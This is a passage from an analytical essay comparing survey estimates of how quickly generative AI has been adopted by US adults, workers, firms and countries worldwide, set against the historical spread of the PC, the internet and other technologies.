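Bick and colleagues take their figures on computers from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. The survey first asked about computers in October 1984 and asked again five times by 2003. It added a question about internet use in 2001. For the internet's early years, Bick and colleagues rely on the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that has used subscriber data since 1995 to estimate internet use among people of all ages.

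The data on generative AI come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. The survey defines generative AI and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Workers then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which copies the wording of the government's question about computers. All respondents also answer a question about use outside work, and anyone who says yes to either question counts as a user.

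The survey company Qualtrics finds the respondents among about 15 million people who have signed up to take surveys. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that each completed survey costs $5.50, of which the respondent receives 30% to 50%. About 5,000 people now take part every quarter. Qualtrics invites a mix of people that resembles the population and drops anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time.

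The sample still doesn't match the population exactly. In late 2024, people aged 18 to 24 made up 11.7% of respondents but 15.0% of the population, so on age alone each should count as about 1.28 people (15.0 / 11.7). The researchers adjust these weights for one characteristic at a time, including schooling, income, employment and occupation, and repeat the cycle until the sample matches the population on all of them.

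People who join online panels may be keener on technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured. The researchers asked a second online panel the same questions in December 2024 and got nearly the same result, but that panel could have the same bias.

A better check comes from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel from random samples of postal addresses. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 49% of all adults used chatbots in February 2026, but only 23% of those aged 65 or over. If about 22% of adults are that old, the share among younger adults must be

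(49 − 0.22 × 23) / 0.78 ≈ 56%

Bick and colleagues found 58% in the same month, for all generative AI, not only chatbots. Any bias from the online panel therefore seems small.

### The question that hid some users

Bick and colleagues report in *Management Science* that 45% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. Among workers, 27% had used it for their job in the previous week, 10% on every workday and 17% on some workdays. An earlier version of the study, a working paper from February 2025, gave lower figures for the same period: 39.6% of adults used it at all, 23% of workers used it weekly and 9% used it every workday.

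The difference comes from the order of the questions. The original survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. In August 2025 the researchers randomly assigned some respondents to this version and others to one that began by asking whether they used generative AI. In the original order, 79.6% said they had heard of it, compared with 88.4% in the new one. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people had denied having heard of it to avoid further questions.

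Among people who had heard of generative AI, a similar share used it in both groups. The original order had therefore hidden users and non-users alike. Scaling up the old figure in proportion gives

39.6% × 88.4 / 79.6 ≈ 44%

which is close to the published 45%. The researchers reweighted their 2024 data to match the new order.

The correction also changed their conclusion about work. In 1984, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. The working paper found that 26.5% used generative AI for theirs, and concluded that it was spreading at work as fast as the PC had. The corrected share is about 32%, so the published version says it is spreading faster. The new order is also closer to the 1984 survey, which simply asked workers whether they used a computer. The older conclusion still appears in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, from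 July 2026, which says that generative AI is spreading as rapidly as PCs did.

The researchers may have raised the 2024 figures slightly too much. They assume that the old question order hid as many users in 2024 as in 2025, because the share of respondents who said they had heard of generative AI was almost the same in both years. But Gottfried and colleagues found that many more Americans had heard of chatbots by early 2026 than in August 2024. If awareness was already growing by 2025 while the share reporting it stayed flat, the old order must have hidden fewer users in 2024. The uncorrected 39.6% is a cautious lower figure, and it is still about twice the internet's share two years after its launch.

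### The figures since 2024

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) publish quarterly results in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and two companion series, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. The table combines these results with the corrected 2024 figures for use outside work. The middle column gives the share of workers, and the others give shares of all adults aged 18 to 64.

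| Survey wave | Any use | For work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 48.6% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 49.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 51.3% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 54.8% |

The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) gives a trivially different figure of 54.6% for August 2025. The May 2026 figure was still the latest when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated its monitor of adoption surveys, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), on 18 November 2026.

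Overall use has risen in every wave, by about 17 percentage points in total over 21 months. Work use fell by about two points between the first two waves, but with samples of only 3,238 and 3,697 workers, chance alone can easily produce a change of that size.

Early users of generative AI resemble early users of the PC. Workers with a degree were about twice as likely as other workers to use a computer in 1984, and about twice as likely to use generative AI in 2024. Workers under 50 were also more likely than older workers to use each technology. But women were more likely than men to use a computer in 1984, because many secretaries had one, while men were more likely to use generative AI in 2024. That gap has since closed for chatbots, though not for daily use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots in February 2026, and that 27% of men and 20% of women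 used them daily.

### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of AI use at work vary widely. Gallup surveys employees aged 18 and over from a randomly recruited panel and reports the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Poleg (2026) charts weekly use from data that Bick and colleagues collect. The table lists these with the other recent estimates.

| What counts as use at work | Source | Date | Share of workers |
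|---|---|---|---|
| AI, a few times a year or more | Gallup | August 2026 | 53% |
| Generative AI, yes or no | Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | 45% |
| Generative AI, in the past week | Poleg | May 2026 | nearly 40% |
| Chatbots, for tasks at work | Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 38% |
| AI, a few times a week or more | Gallup | August 2026 | 32% |
| AI, daily | Gallup | August 2026 | 16% |

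The estimates differ mostly because the surveys ask different questions. Gallup asks about AI in general, which can include tools that aren't generative, and its widest category includes people who use AI only a few times a year. Someone who tried a chatbot twice in the past year might count as a user in Gallup's survey but answer no when Bick and colleagues ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Surveys of firms vary even more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 41% of workers who used generative AI in November 2025 with the roughly 18% of firms that had adopted AI by the end of that year.

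Surveys of the general public have the same problem. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that 60% of adults had ever used AI to search for information, a higher share than Bick and colleagues found for all uses of generative AI a few weeks later. The AP-NORC figure includes people who tried it only once, and "AI" can include more than chatbots. A Census Bureau survey from June 2025 gave 57%, but USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) explains that respondents were reporting whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, so one user was enough for a whole household to count.

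Changes in question wording can also distort a trend within one survey. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) shows ChatGPT use among all adults rising from 18% in 2023 to 23%, 34% and then 44% in 2026. Before 2026, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. In 2026 it changed the question and also asked about other chatbots, so growth in use may not explain all of the last ten-point rise.

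The surveys differ most on daily use. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. Since 62% of adults use it, daily users make up about 16% of adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of all adults, or half of users, used chatbots daily. Bick and colleagues ask whether people used generative AI every day in the previous week, while Pew asks how often they generally use chatbots. Someone who used a chatbot on six of the last seven days would not count as a daily user under the first question but might well answer "daily" to the second.

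Of the three surveys about work that the Stanford lab follows, one, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, shows a recent fall in use, while the other two show use still rising towards 50%. Gallup's figures also show a rise. In a February 2026 survey of 23,717 people, Gallup (2026) found that 13% of employees used AI daily, and the share had reached 16% by August.

People may also use generative AI without counting themselves as users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, but only 49% used chatbots. Including those readers would raise the total, but many of them didn't choose to use the technology, because the search engine showed them the summaries without being asked.

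### Computers and chatbots three years after launch

Bick and colleagues measure PC adoption from August 1981, when IBM released its first PC. They measure internet adoption from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. For generative AI, they start from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

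Their first comparison lacked a matching figure for computers. The researchers first measured generative AI use after two years, but the government did not ask about computers until three years and two months after IBM's launch. Generative AI reached that age at the end of January 2026, just before the February wave, so the two can now be compared directly.

| | Computers, October 1984 | Generative AI, February 2026 |
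|---|---|---|
| Any use, adults aged 18 to 64 | about 20% | 58% |
| For work, workers | 25% | 43% |
| At home or outside work | 5% | 51% |

The 1984 figures probably make PC adoption look faster than it was. They include people who used terminals, and the Apple II and two other popular computers had gone on sale in 1977. Measured from 1977, computers took seven years to reach these shares. But the 1984 question covered only computers at home, while people can use a chatbot anywhere.

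The comparison at work is the least certain, because the 25% figure for computers in 1984 comes from a yes-or-no question, which does not show how many of those workers used a computer every day. A secretary with a word processor probably did. If most of the others did too, daily computer use at work in 1984 was higher than daily use of generative AI at work is now, which Gallup puts at 16%. The published finding that generative AI has spread faster at work holds for any use, but may not hold for routine use.

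### What a free product changes

Most people can try a chatbot at no extra cost, whereas a home computer was expensive in 1984 and getting online in the 1990s took a modem and a subscription. By 2022, about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming called computers and the internet "base layers" that made generative AI easy to adopt.

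In a threshold model, this difference alone could produce most of the gap outside work. Suppose 50 people in 100 would get some benefit from a new product, but only five would get enough to justify paying $2,000 for it. Adoption would be 5% at $2,000 and 50% if the product were free, even though people value it the same in both cases.

Workers rarely paid for the computers on their desks, so the comparison at work depends less on what users had to spend. The share of people using generative AI at work was 1.7 times the share using computers at work when those were equally new, while outside work it was about ten times the share for computers. We would expect this pattern if price explains much of the difference in adoption. Price still mattered at work, because an employer had to buy each computer, whereas an employee can open a free chatbot without asking anyone.

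People did take up generative AI faster, but that speed is weak evidence that it is more useful than the PC was. A technology with many users can still affect schools, offices and the news, even if few of them would pay for it.

### Where the lead over the internet comes from

The internet is a harder test than the PC because it also spread quickly. Bick and colleagues estimate that 20% of Americans used it two years after its 1995 launch and 60% after seven years, an average rise of 8 percentage points a year. Use of generative AI rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026, or just under 10 points a year.

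Logistic slopes, which allow for the different starting levels, are also similar. With a ceiling of 100% for both, the internet's slope over those five years is

(ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.20 / 0.80)) / 5 ≈ 0.36

and the same calculation for generative AI since August 2024 gives about 0.40. The PC was far slower. It went from 20% of adults three years after launch to 70% after 22 years, which implies a slope of about 0.12.

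Generative AI gained most of its lead over the internet in its first two years. It reached 45% by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. A straight line between the two figures above puts the internet at 45% after about five years, so generative AI was more than three years ahead. By May 2026 it was still only about three and a half years ahead. A small difference in slope could also come from the data, since the internet figures are rounded and the early ones include children and pensioners.

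The size of that early lead depends on the start date. OpenAI had offered developers access to an earlier text model, GPT-3, since 2020, and Midjourney opened to the public some months before ChatGPT. Counting from mid-2020 would make generative AI about four years old in August 2024 and cut its lead over the internet to roughly one year. But a researcher who dates generative AI from its first limited release should date the internet the same way. Hannemyr's start date of 1989 would add six years to the internet's time and restore the lead. Counting from the start of AI research in the 1950s would make generative AI look very slow, but it would measure how long the technology took to invent rather than how fast people adopted it.

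Generative AI reached a large share of American adults in fewer years after launch than the PC or the internet did, and this holds for any reasonable choice of dates or surveys. Its use has also grown more steeply than PC use did. There is little sign so far that it has grown more steeply than internet use did once both were widespread.

### Two years at one college

Adoption can be much faster than the national average where conditions favour it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025 and asked when they had first used generative AI for academic work. The first and last figures below come from the paper, and the others are calculated from the share of users who started in each semester.

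| By the end of | Share of students using generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2023, before the spring semester | 9.4% |
| Spring 2023 | 21% |
| Autumn 2023 | 37% |
| Spring 2024 | 57% |
| Autumn 2024 | 82.7% |

A logistic curve through the first and last points, with a ceiling of 100%, has a slope of about 1.9, nearly twice the slope for hybrid corn in Iowa, the fastest adopter among the farming states described earlier.

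Students had little reason to wait, because much of their work is reading and writing, which chatbots can help with, and they did not need to pay. Among those who used AI, 88% used the free version of ChatGPT and 13% the paid one. Adoption still varied with the kind of work, at 87% among students of natural sciences and 54% among students of literature.

The final figure is fairly reliable, even though only 27% of students responded and those who used AI may have been more willing to do so. A separate survey by the student newspaper, with a 37% response rate, found that 85% used AI in their classes. Surveys at Harvard and of American students in general gave similar results.

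The earlier shares are less certain than that figure because they depend on students' memories of when they started using AI. Contractor and Reyes also count anyone who had stopped using AI as a non-adopter in every semester. This makes the early shares too low and the rise too steep, though only 6% of students had stopped. The table also tracks only the students enrolled in late 2024, rather than everyone enrolled in each semester. The first-years among them were still at school in 2023, and some may have started using AI only when they arrived at college.

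The students' lead over other Americans also shrinks when only frequent use is counted. In late 2024, 83% of the students used generative AI, compared with 46% of adults aged 18 to 64. But 37% of the students used it at least a few times a week, while 25% of adults had used it on more than one day in the previous week. Almost a quarter of the students used it a few times a semester.

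## How far has generative AI spread within firms and working time?

In the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In an international survey of senior executives a few months earlier, 78% said their firms used it. Both figures count firms that use AI at all, however little. In a December 2025 survey, American employees reported using it for an average of about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week.

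Most surveys of firms measure the use of AI in general, so they overstate how many firms use generative AI. They also provide little data on companies that connect AI directly to their own software or hand whole tasks to agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves. Use may be deepening fastest in those companies.

### One workplace, three rates

Suppose a law firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. Thirty of them use a free chatbot for two hours a week without telling the partners. A survey of workers would find that 30% use AI. A survey of firms would count the firm as a non-user, because the partner who fills in the form doesn't know about the chatbot. Employees use AI for 60 of the firm's 4,000 weekly working hours, or 1.5%.

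An insurer could show the opposite pattern if its software used AI to sort every incoming claim but no employee ever opened a chatbot. The firm would have adopted AI even though none of its workers had, and counting the hours that people spend with AI would miss all of the claim sorting.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find evidence of both patterns using extra questions from the Census Bureau's business survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in some part of the business. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. In Allen's comparison, 41% of workers used generative AI, so even if everyone at the adopting firms used it, the remaining 9% of workers must have had employers that reported no use. The true share is probably higher, since many people at adopting firms don't use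 AI. The comparison is rough because the worker survey also covers people outside the business survey, such as government staff.

### A question with three wordings

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks. The AI question covers the previous two weeks, but the Bureau has changed the rest of its wording twice, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The table takes the wordings from Willison, early figures from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and later figures from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists the results of each survey.

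| Wording in use | What the business had to have used | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to November 2025 | "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| From 17 November 2025 | "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

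A restaurant that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could answer no to the first version of the question and yes to the second. The jump from about 10% to 17% therefore mostly reflects the broader wording rather than new adopters. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% over the next 46 weeks is better evidence of diffusion because the wording stayed the same.

The Bureau made the latest change to comply with a presidential order. The change could lower reported use, because some people may not recognise the new name, or raise it, because the new examples, which include generative tools for marketing and coding, may remind others of something they use. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9% after the change, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. Even if all those businesses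 used AI, the total would be only about 39%.

AI adoption varies with firm size, but does not rise steadily with it. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine and 23.3% of those with up to four.

### Why executives report more

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany, and Macquarie University runs the one in Australia. The share of firms using AI was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The average was 69%, but the most common use, generating text with large language models, was found in only 41% of firms.

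The researchers repeated the survey between May and July 2026 and added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. The October revision of the paper puts the new average adoption rate at 78%, according to a summary by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that American firms still had the highest rate and that Mexican and South African firms had the lowest. Because Mexico and South Africa pull the average down, adoption in the original four countries has probably risen by more than the nine-point increase in the average.

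Other measures fall between the Census Bureau's and the executives'. Ramp, which handles business payments, counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. More than half of the businesses in its data did so in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Payment data exclude free chatbots and AI features inside other software, and Ramp's customers may not resemble other firms. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui for the consultancy McKinsey, reports a still higher rate, though 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026).

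| Source | What counts as adoption | Date | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 25% |
| World Bank, from Orrell | Some form of AI, US firms | 2025–26 | 43% |
| Ramp, from Benaich | A payment for AI during the month | September 2026 | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any AI technology on a list, US firms | November 2025 | 78% |
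| McKinsey, from Benaich | Regular use in at least one business function, 97 countries | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |

The executives' figure for the United States is three times the Census Bureau's, and differences in the survey questions probably account for much of the gap. Yotzov and colleagues show executives a list that includes text generation, visual content creation and robotics, and ask them to tick whatever their firm uses. Someone who would answer no to a general question about AI might recognise a tool on the list. An executive may also count employees' informal use, which another respondent might leave out. Firm size alone can't explain the gap, since even among the largest businesses in the Census survey the figure is only 41%.

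Yotzov and colleagues defend their data by showing that sales and employment in their American and British panels closely track national totals. This suggests that the firms are typical in those respects, but it doesn't establish what executives mean by a firm "using" AI. The Census figure is the safer guide to how many firms knowingly use AI in a given fortnight, while the executives' figure is closer to the share of firms in which anyone uses it for any purpose.

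### Do firms plan to give up generative AI?

The October revision contains a puzzling forecast: in most of the seven countries, fewer firms expect to use generative AI in three years than use it now, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The largest expected falls are in the United States, Britain and Germany. Firms expect to increase every other use of AI, especially data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. On net, 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some.

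A net increase of 4 percentage points could mean that 4% of firms will start using AI and none will stop, or that 7% will start and 3% will stop. Either way, executives expect the share of firms using AI to rise only from 78% to 82%.

Some firms may really intend to drop generative AI because it has disappointed them. But their expectations for AI as a whole are still rising, so most of those giving up text generation must plan to use AI in some other form. They may expect language models to become part of larger systems, and so choose "data processing" for what they now call text generation. Others may have thought a question about future use meant new purchases, and left out tools they already had.

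Firms' use of AI was still rising in September 2026, by both the Census Bureau's measure and Ramp's payments data. Firms have also become fairly good at predicting their use six months ahead. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared forecasts in the Census survey with later use. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The forecasts may since have become too low. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), no more than 23% of businesses surveyed between December and early May expected to use AI within six months, but 24.6% were using it by early October.

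There is no comparable record for three-year forecasts, because language models have not been in common use long enough for one to exist. The predicted fall is therefore weak evidence that firms will abandon generative AI. The small net gain is more informative because it doesn't depend on how executives classify their tools. If the executives are right, any large increase in business use of AI will have to come from firms that already have it.

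### How much of the working week?

Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how long they personally used AI in a typical week. In the first wave, 28% said not at all, 41% up to an hour, 24% one to five hours and 7% more than five hours. The average was about 1.5 hours, but it depends on what the researchers assume about each group. Taking half an hour, three hours and eight hours for the three groups of users gives

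0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 8 ≈ 1.5 hours

If the heaviest users averaged 20 hours instead of eight, the result would be 2.3 hours. A survey with these categories would also miss a programmer's increase from six hours a week to thirty.

British executives had also answered this question earlier in 2025. In less than a year, their average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week, and the share who used AI rose from 55% to 75%. Average use per user therefore rose from about 1.6 hours (0.9 / 0.55) to 1.9 (1.4 / 0.75). Most of the growth in average use came from new users rather than existing users spending more time.

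The figure of 1.8 hours a week for employees comes from a companion survey of about 3,000 Americans. Bick, Blandin and Deming's February 2025 working paper estimated that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of American work hours in late 2024 and saved time equal to 1.4% of all work hours. The newer figure is 4.5% of a 40-hour week, near the top of the earlier range. Use may have grown, but the two surveys asked different questions and the earlier range is too wide to show by how much.

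Bick and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it. People with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use it, so adoption must depend on more than the nature of the work.

Firms' spending suggests that they may use AI more than employees' hours of use show. In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed (2026) surveyed American firms about their AI spending, including hardware, training and IT support as well as subscriptions, and found that they planned a clear increase. In the October revision of the executive survey, a group of American firms expected to spend about $2,000 per employee in 2026. An employee who uses AI for 1.8 hours a week uses it for about 90 hours a year, so the cost would be roughly $22 per hour of use, which seems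 high for chatbots alone. A few heavy spenders may account for much of it, and some of the money pays for preparation, but firms may also be paying for AI that runs without an employee operating it.

### Work that runs without a user

Companies can connect their own software to an AI model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Appel, McCrory and colleagues compare this traffic with conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. They classify a use as automation if the user delegates a task, and as augmentation if the user learns from the model, works on a task with it step by step, or asks it to check something.

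In August 2025, automation made up 77% of business uses through the API, compared with about half of uses on the website. The share of website conversations in which someone delegated a complete task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. These figures depend on which AI model classified the conversations. For the same period, a newer version of Claude classified 49% of website uses as automation and an older version classified 45%, though both versions' results showed a rise in delegation.

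These figures cover one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for programming. They are shares of Claude's traffic, not of the customers' work, so a firm that sends ten fully automated requests a day would appear more automated than one whose staff spend all day working through problems with a chatbot.

Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will have to reorganise their data before they can automate complex work, because the model needs the right information for each task. These firms face a smaller version of the problem factory owners had with electric motors. Price seems to matter less so far, since the tasks businesses automated most tended to cost more.

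The best recent figures on AI agents come from McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, reported by Tinkoff and colleagues. In organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. About 20% of all respondents, and 31% at the large organisations, were scaling up agents that write software. Almost a third said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with these tools.

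A count of adopters would miss most of this. A company that gave its staff a chatbot in 2023 and has agents writing much of its code in 2026 counts as one adopter in both years. Hours of use could even fall if an employee spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works for three hours. McKinsey's figures make it likely that use is deepening in large companies, but they can't show by how much. Respondents interpret "scaling" for themselves, and the figures count organisations that use agents, not the work the agents do.

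### What firms have gained so far

If firms used AI for much of their work, it should noticeably affect output or jobs. But in the first wave of the executive survey, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Yotzov and colleagues estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29% over those three years. The October revision gives 0.2 percentage points a year, or about 0.6% over three years, which is twice as much but still small.

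The productivity gains from generative AI are small partly because it assists so little working time. If the time savings that workers reported in 2024 had all gone into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 1.4%. The actual gain was probably smaller, since some people presumably used the time for other things. Even a tool that is very useful for some tasks can have only a modest effect on a firm that uses it for a twentieth of its working hours.

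In the Census Bureau's latest supplement, which Tabarrok summarises, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their employment over six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that deployed AI in business functions and invested in their operations to support it were more likely to have seen employment fall. After accounting for those two factors, they found no such link for workers' own use of AI. This fits the idea that AI changes a business more when the firm builds it into its operations, but firms that were already cutting staff may instead have been more willing to automate.

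In Europe, too, productivity gains are associated with more integrated uses of AI. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found that labour productivity was higher where more firms used AI between 2021 and 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, neither of which requires a chatbot. This may partly be because more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, since Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms that were already more productive were more likely to use it.

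National productivity figures add little evidence about how far generative AI has spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the pickup in American productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. They also judge that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### Compared with earlier business technologies

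Mansfield found that it took 5 to 10 years on average for half of the major firms in an industry to begin using an innovation. The closest measure in the Census data is the share of businesses with at least 250 employees that use AI. It rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October, nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch. Large firms are therefore adopting AI at close to the fastest pace in Mansfield's range, or even faster according to the executives' answers. This pace is not surprising, because Mansfield studied mostly expensive equipment, whereas a chatbot needs hardly any investment.

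For businesses of all sizes, the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% between November 2025 and October 2026 implies a logistic slope of about 0.50 if the ceiling is 100%. That is about the same as Alabama's slope for hybrid corn and half of Iowa's. If the ceiling is 50%, the slope is about 0.69. Less than a year of data is too little to determine which ceiling is right.

Measured by intensity of use, generative AI has spread faster than the electric motor did. Motors supplied less than 5% of American factory power some 16 years after they first reached factories, while AI assisted a similar share of working time three years after ChatGPT's launch. The two shares are not equivalent, because a motor supplied all the power for the machines it drove, whereas a person using a chatbot still does much of the work.

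## Is generative AI reaching poorer countries as quickly and as fully?

ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its launch, but people in poorer countries still use generative AI much less than people in richer ones. Microsoft estimates that about 29% of working-age people in the Global North (the richer industrialised countries) used it in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16% in the Global South, which covers most of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. Differences in internet access may account for almost half of that gap.

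### How soon it arrived

WIPO reports that ChatGPT reached virtually every country within days, but a handful of users is enough for a country to count. Some very large countries were also exceptions. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia at launch, though some people there used it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The Chinese company Baidu opened its own chatbot to the general public at the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch. In Italy, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. These delays are very short compared with the 51 years the telephone took to reach the average country.

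Lack of access keeps out far more people than blocking does. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the electricity, connectivity or computing needed to use AI. Many of them live in countries that generative AI reached within a week of its release.

### Claude conversations per person

The Anthropic Economic Index compares use of Claude in more than 150 countries. Appel and colleagues sampled one million Claude.ai conversations from August 2025 and divided each country's share of them by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of the conversations and 1% of the working-age population scores 2.

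| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Australia | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Singapore had about 17 times as many conversations per working-age person as India, and 23 times as many as Nigeria. Across all countries, the score correlates strongly with income, but income isn't the only influence. Within the United States, Utah scores almost as high as Washington, DC, and higher than California.

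People in low-scoring countries also use Claude for a narrower range of work. Programming makes up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide. Perhaps the first users in a poorer country are mostly software developers, who already have good computers and internet connections and often read English.

The index covers only Claude, so a country where everybody used ChatGPT or a Chinese chatbot would score close to zero. VPNs can also make conversations appear to come from a different country, which could inflate the score of a small hub such as Singapore. Shared accounts matter less, because the index counts conversations rather than people.

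The benchmark also seems to cover only part of the world. India has 7.2% of the conversations and a score of 0.27, which implies that it has about 27% of the people in the comparison (7.2 / 0.27). But it has less than a fifth of the world's working-age population, so the comparison must leave out some large countries, probably including China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

### Microsoft's estimates

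Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period, rather than counting conversations with one product. Its figures therefore measure how widely generative AI is used, but not how heavily. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the estimates come from anonymised usage data that the company collects and then adjusts for the devices and operating systems common in each country, for internet access and for population.

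The latest edition came out on 21 September 2026 and covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The last row of the table comes from a report on that edition by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), and the other rows come from Microsoft's previous edition. The ratios are calculated from the shares.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio of North to South |
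|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Individual countries vary much more. The latest figures are 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% for Singapore, but only 13.4% for Thailand.

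Microsoft's estimates of adoption levels are doubtful. Its latest figure for the United States is 33.0% of working-age people, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Yet Bick and colleagues found in May that 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and the slightly different age range can't explain a gap of almost two to one. If Microsoft's method misses nearly half of American users, it may miss a different proportion elsewhere. The risk is probably greatest where most people go online only by phone, because Microsoft likely has less data on what they do and has to rely more on adjustments.

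Surveys, by contrast, can overstate use. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, compares a survey in which 97.5% of Kenyan adults who were online had used an AI tool in the past month with another report that put use at 8.7%. The survey left out people who are offline, but that can't explain the whole gap, because only about 9% of Kenyans would then be online, and the real share is much higher. The survey may also have reached unusually keen users or counted more kinds of tool, and the 8.7% figure may be too low.

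### Is the gap really widening?

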